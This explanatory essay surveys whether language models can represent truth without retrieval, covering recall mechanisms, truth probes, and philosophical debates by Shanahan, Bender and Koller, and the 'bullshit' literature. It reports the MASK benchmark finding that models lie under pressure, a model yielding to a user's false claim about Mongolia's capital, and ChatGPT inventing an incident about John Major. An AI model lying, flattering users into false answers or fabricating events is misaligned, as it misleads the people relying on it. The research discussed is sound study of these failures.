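# Whether language models can represent truth without external retrieval

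## Language models, retrieval and what representing truth could mean

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it returns a probability for every word or word-part that could come next. It can write a whole answer by repeatedly picking one, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Many of these products can also search the web, but a model working alone cannot look anything up, so its answers have to come from what it learned in training.

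Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can represent truth. Some hold that a system that only predicts words cannot tell a true sentence from a false one. Others report that the model's internal activity differs measurably between true and false sentences. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "language model" and "represent truth". In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) reserves the term "language model" for a function from a sequence of text pieces to a probability distribution over the next piece, and treats a chatbot as a larger system containing that function. Shanahan doubts that the word "belief" fits the bare model. This strict sense of "language model" is the useful one for asking what a model can do without retrieval, meaning without documents or search results fetched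 when it is asked a question.

### How a model answers a question

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows the question "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" through a language model step by step. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Species" can pick up information from "wrote" and "Origin". Then a small network reworks each token's list separately.

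Both steps add to the list instead of replacing it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the update at layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed for a token by that layer. After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, which gives one score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the Darwin example "Charles" should come out high. Software picks a token, usually a probable one, appends it and runs the whole thing again, and "Darwin" follows.

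The prediction depends only on the last hidden state, so if a model computes something about whether a statement is true, and this affects what it writes, the computation has to leave a trace in the hidden states. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these states, which is why so much of the research on truth in language models examines them.

A language model computes its predictions using numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta, has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. In the first phase, pretraining, the training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. A model trained on many sentences that credit *A Room of One's Own* to Virginia Woolf learns to predict her name in such sentences. If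 the documents credited the book to someone else, the same procedure would teach the model to predict that name instead, because no step checks whether the documents are accurate.

A model that has only been pretrained is a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that, when told to translate "The small dog" into French, replied in English that the small dog crossed the road. Developers therefore train the model further. Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction on many thousands of instructions with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response can still be false. In one published pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie, it claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". A further stage rewards correct answers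 on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check them. Correctness therefore does play a part in training, but mainly where answers are easy to check.

After training, the weights stay fixed. A user's prompt changes only the hidden states, so the model retains nothing from a conversation once it ends.

### Answering from memory, from documents and by searching

In the closed-book set-up, the model receives only the Darwin question, so if it answers "Charles Darwin", the answer must have come from its weights. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) named the task "closed-book" to contrast it with earlier tests, which supplied an article containing the answer or let the model consult an outside source.

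In a second set-up, software outside the model fetches passages that look relevant and adds them to the input with the question, so the model can take the name from a passage. This helps even when the passage contains nothing new to the model. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small open models on questions first closed-book and then with a passage from their own pretraining data. All of them became much more accurate with the passage, although the relative gain was smaller for larger models. So a model can have trained on a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

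An agent starts its own searches. Developers let the model generate actions such as SEARCH(), and when it generates one, software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which a model searches for "Front Row", a media program, finds nothing under that name, then tries "Front Row (software)" and gets its page. The decision to search is itself a token prediction, and an agent might well answer the Darwin question from its weights without searching.

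Search makes a large difference to accuracy. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on checking factual claims, closed-book and with search, and found gains of 27.0 to 42.1 percentage points, leaving out the cases where a model declined to answer. But recalling a fact, reading a document and running a search are partly separate abilities. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored them with separate sets of questions. Among the models of late 2025, OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on the closed-book part and Claude 4.5 Opus only 30.6%. When the task was to stay faithful to a supplied document, the order flipped: 36.2% for o3, 62.1% for Claude. (The closed-book questions were ones that other models had found hard, all with answers in Wikipedia, so a low score there mostly reflects failure to recall things that were probably in the training data.)

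In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) compares language models with and without retrieval by how their errors could be discovered. Training text includes the results of past checking. For example, publishers, librarians and historians established long ago who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and a model trained on their writing inherits the results. Without retrieval or search, however, new discoveries cannot affect the model's answers after training. Retrieval and search let current records influence the output, but this counts as correction only if the evidence is independent enough to expose a mistake and the output then improves.

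### Four questions in one

"Can a language model represent truth without retrieval?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Does the model store facts?
2. Does something inside it differ between true statements and false ones?
3. Does that difference follow the world, or only the training text?
4. Does it affect what the model outputs?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A telephone directory stores facts, but nothing in it marks a wrong number as wrong. Similarly, a model might reliably continue the Darwin question with "Charles" without having an internal state that distinguishes "Darwin wrote The Origin of Species" from "Wallace wrote The Origin of Species". Alfred Russel Wallace is a plausible wrong answer because he arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin.

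Herrmann and Levinstein argue that to represent truth, a model must not only store information but also tag sentences internally as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and use those tags in working out what to write. They set four requirements, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The tag should be accurate on statements that the model ought to get right. It should be coherent, so that "Darwin wrote The Origin of Species" and "Darwin is the author of The Origin of Species" get the same tag and the denial gets the opposite one. It should be uniform, working the same way for books as for cities or numbers. Finally, the model should use the tag, which researchers can test by altering the hidden state and watching the output. If pushing the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false leads it to recommend taking a newspaper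 out into the rain, that is evidence that the model uses the tag.

The third question is hard to answer because researchers can only test a truth tag on statements whose truth is settled, and those statements tend to have other things in common. For example, they may be easy to verify online, believed by most Westerners, or accepted by scientists. A tag for any of these properties would look like a tag for truth on most test sets. Imagine a model trained on a library in which every book wrongly credits *The Origin of Species* to Wallace. An internal signal that marked the Wallace sentence as true would be tracking agreement with the library rather than truth. Ordinary training data is mostly accurate, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a signal tracks.

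Some philosophers would also ask whether a model has beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but points out that this is not enough to make them beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but a person can picture Wallace writing Darwin's book without making a mistake, because a mental picture does not have to be true.

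### Confidence, majority opinion and honesty

Three other things are easy to take for truth when they show up in a model's behaviour.

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer. A probability of 0.95 on "Charles" describes the model's prediction, and would do so even if Wallace had written the book. Confidence is informative when the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Jurafsky and Martin list poor calibration among the remaining faults of language models.

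TruthfulQA, a well-known set of test questions, collects cases where majority opinion is false. Models tend to repeat common human falsehoods on it, which *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes as consistent with a training objective that has no built-in preference for truth. This tendency has not changed consistently with scale, since larger models at first did worse on TruthfulQA and still larger ones later did better. A model can also be asked separately for its own answer and its estimate of public opinion. In an exchange reproduced in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a user asks whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia while insisting that it is really Erdenet, and the model has to give its own answer and estimate how many people would say "true". Its written reasoning names Ulaanbaatar as the capital and puts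 the share at about half, but its final answer is "false", which contradicts the fact it recalled. Perhaps it gave way to the user, or perhaps it lost track of which claim it was judging.

A speaker is honest when what they say matches what they hold true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to separate honesty from accuracy in language models. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false, and it lies if it states something other than its belief in order to get someone to accept the statement. A model that wrongly believes the answer is Wallace and says "Wallace" is honest but inaccurate. If it correctly believes the answer is Darwin but credits Wallace in a press release to please a client, it is accurate but lying. The paper treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure, provided that the answer stays consistent when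 the question is repeated or reworded. Across 30 models from early 2025 and before, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases designed to tempt it to lie. Among the 27 models compared by training compute, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Because a model may state something it doesn't believe, a false statement is weak evidence about what the model represents.

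### Probes and AUROC

Researchers use probes to look past a model's output. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that receives only a hidden state. The researcher runs many labelled statements through the model, records the hidden state at the last token of each, trains the probe to sort true from false, and tests it on new statements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to guessing from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. In the simplest case, the hidden states of true and false statements lie towards opposite sides, and the line running from one side to the other is a truth direction. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a known danger of probes in general, which is that the probe may learn the task by itself and reveal little about the model.

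A probe usually gives a score, not a plain yes or no. Here are invented scores for six statements.

| Statement | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species* | true | 0.9 |
| Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* | true | 0.7 |
| Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* | true | 0.4 |
| Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species* | false | 0.6 |
| Jane Austen wrote *Frankenstein* | false | 0.3 |
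| Darwin wrote *A Room of One's Own* | false | 0.2 |

The usual summary is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Three true and three false statements make nine pairs. The true statement scores higher in all but one, where the true Woolf statement scores 0.4 and the false Wallace statement scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that false statements almost always score higher than true ones, so reversing the scores would separate them well.

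AUROC measures only ranking. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same probe classifies only four of the six statements correctly. If all the scores are halved, the probe calls every statement false and gets three right, but the AUROC is still 0.89. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that the scores are calibrated, nor does it provide a cut-off that would work on new material.

The measure also quantifies the gap between confidence and truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with scores taken from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to "True" when asked about an answer. On three ordinary question sets, with Qwen2-7B, that probability reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a simple probe. On TruthfulQA, across the models in the study, output-based scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.64 while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94, because the models were confidently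 wrong. Misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA can separate a truth signal from a confidence signal, which ordinary quiz questions can hardly do because the two signals agree on most of them. However, a probe trained on labelled misconceptions may simply have learned to recognise misconceptions.

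## The argument that a language model has no check on truth

There would be no point in searching a model's hidden states for a truth signal if a language model could not possibly have one. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued that it could not. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A bare language model does one thing. Given some text, it estimates which words are likely to come next, going by the statistics of human writing.
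2. It does this whatever the text is about. It continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Armstrong's walk is a fact about the world and Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, but that difference is visible only to the people reading.
3. To tell true from false, a system needs something outside itself to measure its words against, such as the world or the agreement of other speakers.
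4. A bare language model has neither.
5. So its internal mechanisms, whatever they turn out to be, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts.
6. Belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell true from false, so a bare model has no beliefs.

Shanahan accepts that a model can "encode" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, though it would be a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is. On this view, the model has learned which words follow which, and it is a category mistake to confuse that with knowing a fact. Shanahan argues that if knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" were the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, then knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" would be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

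The test shows that the two kinds of knowledge are different, but a system could have both. In both the Armstrong and Frodo examples, the model returns probabilities for the next word, but we can infer little from this about how it arrives at them. A calculator shows a row of digits whether it is adding or taking a square root, even though the calculations are different. Text about Frodo is also more likely to go on to mention chapters and Tolkien, and less likely to mention NASA, than text about Armstrong, so distinguishing fiction from fact can help a model predict the next word.

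The larger difficulty is that "sensitive to the truth" can mean either that a system's judgments depend on the facts or that the system can check them against the facts. Someone who has memorised an atlas and sits in a windowless room can still reject the claim that Burundi is north of Rwanda. Her judgment depends on where Burundi is, because the geography shaped the atlas and the atlas shaped her memory. But if a border moved, she would not find out. Shanahan's premises support the conclusion that a bare model is at best in her position, with no way to check or correct what it has. They do not show that nothing in the model differs between true and false statements. Shanahan mentions the indirect route in a footnote, which says a model's symbols are connected to the world only "indirectly and parasitically", through the people who wrote the training text.

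### Adding Wikipedia, pictures and a body

Shanahan imagines supplying the missing check by putting a language model inside a larger system that regularly consults sources such as Wikipedia and edits the model's weights to keep its predictions accurate. It then becomes more tempting to speak of beliefs, but Shanahan thinks such talk could apply only to the whole system. The language model inside it is still a sequence predictor, with no more access to the world than before. The whole system is also very unlike a person. When Alice, a character in the paper, confirms on Wikipedia that Burundi is south of Rwanda, more changes in her than a record of which words follow which.

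The distinction between model and system is less clear here than Shanahan makes it. If the system only pastes Wikipedia's text into the prompt, the model's weights don't change. But if it edits the weights, the model's own predictions change when Wikipedia does, and those changes remain after the rest of the system is disconnected. This differs from pretraining mainly in that the updates continue.

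Adding images to a model's input provides only a limited check on truth. Shanahan describes a model that takes both images and text and outputs "This is a picture of a dog". If most of the dogs in its training pictures sat beside kennels, the model may be responding to the kennel, and may output the same sentence for a picture of a kennel with no dog. Shanahan thinks it would be less problematic to talk of belief if a system made guesses about an image, verified them, perhaps by consulting a person, and then trained its language model not to repeat the false ones.

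Logic is an exception, because valid reasoning does not depend on what the words are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle may be. Shanahan therefore concedes that a model's lack of access to the world is no reason to dismiss its reasoning. The remaining objection is that its reasoning may be unreliable. People trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, because each step of its computation corresponds to a valid step of inference. A language model completes patterns, and doing so may or may not preserve truth. To trust its arguments fully without an outside check, researchers would have to find a mechanism inside the model that follows the logic.

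In logic and much of mathematics, a system can check a statement without observing the world. For example, a program can verify a model's proof using only the proof and the axioms. So a model's lack of access to external reality cannot by itself rule out every kind of sensitivity to truth, although it remains a serious obstacle for facts like the location of Burundi.

Shanahan returned to the subject in 2024 because readers had taken the paper to mean that a chatbot is "just" a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He rejects that reading. The paper was about how to use words, in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein. "Language models do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for saying that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for them, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing.

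Shanahan argues that the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as engineers add capabilities. The bare model only maps text to probabilities and does nothing on its own. A chatbot has behavior, because software samples words from the model and takes turns with a user. But a simple chatbot asked whether a nearby pot is full of water cannot go over, look in and report back, and Shanahan sees this kind of exchange as the original setting for the word "belief". In his view, systems that take in images come closer to that setting, followed by those that fetch web pages or run code, and then robots.

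The clarification makes belief a matter of degree and of how the word is best used. This does not resolve the earlier claim about mechanisms, because whether a hidden state differs between true and false statements does not depend on how we use words. Shanahan does not return to that question in the 2024 note.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a related argument in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between the form of an expression (the marks or sounds) and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that learns from text alone has no way to learn meaning, because the text contains only form.

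The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is a thought experiment about a clever octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages without ever seeing the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful help because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

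If this is right, it also casts doubt on the idea of a truth signal. Whether a sentence is true depends on what it means, so a system with no access to meaning could hardly detect truth. Shanahan borrows the point about communicative intent (a simple chatbot does not know that a person is asking or what that person wants to find out) but takes no position on whether a model's words have meaning.

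Herrmann and Levinstein mention two kinds of reply. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer to things because of facts outside the model. People who never met Aristotle can refer to him by a name they picked up from others, and perhaps a model's use of the name inherits its reference in the same way. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning in the relations between concepts inside a system, and a model could learn many of these relations from text.

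The octopus also has much less text to learn from than a modern model. It has read only the messages of two islanders, who presumably wrote little about fighting bears, while a model has trained on a large part of what people have written about bears, sticks and weapons. This difference doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who would say that more form is still only form. But a researcher can test for a truth signal without settling that dispute, because "Burundi is south of Rwanda" means something in English whatever it means to the model. The researcher can check whether the model's hidden states for true English sentences differ systematically from those for false ones.

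### Is it bullshit?

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow argued more bluntly that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, and that "hallucination" is a misleading name for its errors. For Frankfurt, a liar rejects the authority of the truth, while a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true. Frankfurt adds, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that a bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

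Hicks and colleagues, philosophers at Glasgow, distinguish two kinds of bullshit because a chatbot may have no intentions at all. According to Wyatt's *Output first*, they define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and soft bullshit otherwise. They hold that language models produce at least the soft kind. Fisher explains that they count a speaker as indifferent to anything it has no attitude towards, so a machine without a mind, which has no attitudes, counts as indifferent to truth.

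That makes the charge very easy to prove, but Fisher objects that it also makes the charge too broad. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither is bullshitting, because neither is a speaker or has said anything. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't mention mental states, in which "mindless bullshitting" is answering a factual question without having assessed whether the answer is true or false. Fisher thinks language models do this by default.

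Language models need not bullshit, however. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described one in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was documented, though other users still got false accounts. On Fisher's definition, a system stops bullshitting if it checks its answers before showing them to the user, or replaces them with retrieved information. This holds even if the check fails or the sources are poor, as long as the system takes some account of truth.

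Fisher's definition makes the dispute about mechanism, specifically whether available information that would confirm or refute an answer constrains the model's output. Fisher looks for such a constraint mainly in added software and external sources. But if a model's hidden states encoded that the pond story was false, and this made the model less likely to produce it, that would seem to count as well. Fisher says only that, as far as anyone knows, models do not assess their output for truth.

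Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, also draws on Frankfurt and thinks recent accounts reach their verdict too quickly. According to a blog summary of the paper, the reason is that language models lack the aims and intentions of Frankfurt's bullshitter, even if their output resembles bullshit.

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) would judge whether a model's output is bullshit from the output alone. Wyatt, who develops their idea, reports three reasons for this. First, models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Second, calling a model indifferent likens it to a person who could have cared, and it is doubtful that a model could. Third, the Glasgow account classes every output as bullshit. Wyatt contrasts a chatbot that invents five journal articles with one that finds real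 flaws in a draft paper. Most people would call only the invented list bullshit. Judging only the output fits ordinary usage better, but it makes the word useless for finding out what happens inside a model, since a false answer counts as bullshit whatever produced it.

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Routledge (2025) argues that the replies to Hicks and colleagues by Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan either fail to meet the original argument on its own terms or do so only in part. Routledge instead objects that the Frankfurtian charge has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

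*ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025) argues that Frankfurt's complaint about bullshit does not apply to chatbots. The complaint was a moral one about people who pursue an ulterior motive without regard for truth. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to the truth of the lines but is hardly bullshitting, because the actor has no such motive. Chatbots have no such motive either, and Routledge also denies that they are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet people use it to find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

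The compass analogy is a good answer to the claim that a word predictor must be insensitive to truth, and it also suggests where such a predictor would go wrong. A compass becomes a poor guide close to the pole because magnetic north and geographic north are in different places. Similarly, a model's predictions will be a poor guide wherever the likely words differ from the true ones, as with popular misconceptions. The Shakespeare example also concerns only the output, and a model could supply "Juliet", like "Charles" in the Darwin question, without any internal tag for truth.

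### From "trained to predict" to "insensitive to truth"

Herrmann and Levinstein think that sceptics like Shanahan are wrong to infer how a model predicts text from the fact that training rewards prediction. A system can track truth as a means to some other end. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans track the truth in some domains some of the time because it helped them do that. Text is largely about the world, so tracking what is true might help a model predict text.

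Shanahan had considered a version of this. Neural networks can approximate any computable function, so training might produce mechanisms that deserve names like "knowledge" or "belief", if those are the best way to predict text. Shanahan responds that the model would still have no external reality to check its words against. That is a good reason to deny that the model can check itself, but it leaves open whether training has already given it an internal distinction between true and false statements.

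Models have learned useful distinctions that they were not directly trained to make. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which researchers decoded the state of the board from the internal activity of a model that plays Othello. The model was trained only to predict the next move in a sequence, but keeping track of the board is a good way to do that. Other researchers have found representations of colour and spatial relations in language models.

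The comparison with evolution is weak in one respect, because humans evolved eyes and ears that can correct a false belief, such as one about where a cliff ends, while a text model has only text. Truth helps the model predict that text only to the extent that people write true things, or that knowing the truth helps it anticipate when they won't. *Are language models rational?* raises the possibility that a model might learn its data most efficiently from a simpler but false picture of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply therefore does not show that any model tracks truth, and they don't claim that it does. It shows that a model's being trained to predict does not by itself imply that it is insensitive to truth. Whether a model tracks truth has to be tested, and it helps to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence.

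### Four tests for a truth representation

Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements are meant for this purpose. The table gives examples of passing and failing each one, mostly adapted from theirs.

| Requirement | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Paris is the capital of France" gets the tag true, "Penguins can fly" gets false, and other settled facts mostly come out right | The tags on settled facts are right about half the time |
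| Coherence | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same tag | "Seven is larger than two" gets true, but "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" gets false |
| Uniformity | A probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants | The probe works for the sizes of numbers and fails for the locations of cities |
| Use | Pushing the state for "75 is bigger than 50" towards false makes the model recommend a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one | The same push leaves all the model's answers unchanged |

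Herrmann and Levinstein compare choosing questions for the accuracy test to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter would start with whether there are chairs in the room and leave monetary policy for later. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a developer who controls the training data could deceive a model about almost anything. They chose truth because it is easier to test and because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. A model trained only on false books might therefore fail the test even if it had drawn reasonable conclusions from them.

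A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason, as the two philosophers found when probes that did well on plain statements did poorly on statements containing "not". Researchers can catch some of these cases by checking whether a probe's outputs are coherent, which they can do without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a probe that gives "even" a probability of 0.7 should give "odd" 0.3. Similarly, a probe that works on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and".

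But a tag can be coherent without tracking what is true of the real world. A tag for what is true in Tolkien's novels could consistently mark "Frodo returned to the Shire" as true and every denial of it as false.

Uniformity is the most practical of the requirements. A model might track truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense. But it would not have a single representation of truth that researchers could find on familiar questions and then read on unfamiliar ones. How uniform a model looks also depends on the method used to examine it. If the model represents the truth of a complicated sentence in a later layer than that of a simple one, a probe fixed to one layer will miss it, while a method that checks the right layer for each sentence may find it.

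Whether the model uses a truth tag is the hardest part to test. In grammar, the expected effect of an edit is clear. If a researcher changes the state for "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" where it would have predicted "are". A belief has no single expected effect, because an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but say different things. So when an intervention changes nothing, the model may not use the tag, or the researcher may have looked at the wrong task.

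None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four tests requires a model to find out anything new, so a model could do well on all of them and still be unable to revise what it says after looking at the world, which Shanahan requires of a believer. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should also be coherent over time, for instance when a prompt adds new information, but leave the question open.

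### What a belief is supposed to do

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber and colleagues separate models that might have beliefs from models that do not, on the grounds that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. The standard for the internal states of a model that has only been through pretraining is how well they help predict the training text, so a false state that does this well is working as it should. Even if such a model contained a true picture of the world, that picture would not consist of beliefs, because its truth would be incidental, even if it helped with prediction.

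Further training could change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, then truth becomes part of what the model's internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues disagree here with Shanahan, who thinks that such training changes little. Shanahan gives the example of a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the country loves and half despises. Before fine-tuning, the model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either praise or abuse. Afterwards it produces something bland like "well-known politician", but in Shanahan's view it is still predicting likely words, now ones that raters would approve of.

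The example suits Shanahan's argument because its raters reward tact. Raters could reward truth instead, but Hofweber and colleagues admit that they can reward only what they believe to be true. They also consider connecting a model to the world through a camera, and admit that a camera conveys only how things appear. They point out that philosophers have long raised the same worry about human perception.

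Their account has a stranger consequence. They also allow that a model might have beliefs if its developers trained it on text chosen for being true, but not if the text merely happened to be true. Suppose two developers train on the same true sentences in the same order, one because the sentences are true and the other because they were cheap. The two models could end up with identical weights and answers, so that no probe could tell them apart, yet only the first would be a candidate for having beliefs.

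## How a model recalls a fact and what happens when it cannot

A language model can complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" from its weights alone, and researchers can trace how it does so. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave a widely used account of this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 facts that each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation to see which ones mattered.

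### From a name to an answer

In the early layers, the model gathers information about the subject at the last token of its name, here "Music". Geva and colleagues observed this by multiplying the hidden state at that token by the matrix the model normally uses to score its next word. For "Iron Man", the top-scoring tokens in a late layer of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it.

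Meanwhile the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Attention in later layers then brings the answer over from the subject. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, which suggests that the relation arrives before the answer.

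In this last step, attention selects the answer as well as copying it. When attention supplied the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's hidden state favoured, but first in what attention passed on. So "Apple" would be one of many things the model has gathered about Beats Music, and the relation determines which of them attention picks out. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues saw attention do this for 68% of the facts.

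### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Most of the information about the subject comes from feed-forward layers, the small networks that work alongside attention. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced the share of subject-related tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention over the same stretch reduced it by less than 30%.

Geva and other collaborators had proposed in 2021 that a feed-forward layer works like a memory made of keys and values. Leaving out some details, its output for a hidden state x is

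feed-forward(x) = σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + … + σ(kₙ · x) vₙ

Each key k and each value v is a list of weights. The product k · x measures how well the hidden state matches a key, and σ is a function that turns poor matches into roughly zero. The layer then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. Suppose one key matches audio brands, and its value raises the scores of "headphones" and "Apple". For "Beats Music" the match might be 3, so the layer adds three times that value. A key for Roman emperors might match at −2 and add almost nothing. (Real keys need not be this tidy.)

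This formula gives an output for any hidden state, so unlike a database, it cannot return "no entry" for a name it doesn't contain. A made-up name will probably match some keys a little. For the model to treat a name as unknown, some other part of the computation has to detect that it is unknown.

The account also needs some correction for other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-type models, but found that factual associations are stored more in attention in Qwen-type models, an open family from China. Even in GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose own weights linked subjects to answers. They also cite work in which other researchers changed a fact by editing weights outside its apparent location, so looking for a single location may be a mistake.

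### A name with nothing behind it

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows what recall looks like when there is nothing to recall. It paired real scientists and inventors with made-up names of the same length in tokens, such as "Halvard Kessler", and examined Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft. For the real names, the hidden state at the end of the prompt carried related facts, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie. For the made-up ones it carried only bits of names, such as "Vog" and "von". Phi-2 nevertheless gave specific, confident answers about both, so its confidence could not separate recall from invention. (Other invented answers look much more like recall from the inside, because the model builds them from real associations.)

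Where do the confident answers come from? Perhaps partly from the relation. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, wrote 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations. Among the answers they collected, a nonexistent "Tedoso Hall" was in the United States and a star called "Bolo-03459" was in Scorpius. Their hypothesis is that for some relations a model can get from subject to answer by roughly the same linear map every time:

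answer state ≈ W × subject state + b

Here W and b depend on the relation ("is in the country of") but not on the subject. Such a map returns an answer for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the better a linear map fitted a relation, the more often the model invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84. This is only a correlation, and some relations may be easier to guess, since there are fewer countries than chief executives. But the models also answered more accurately about real subjects when the relation was more linear, so the same structure may contribute to both recall and invention.

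### Recognising a name

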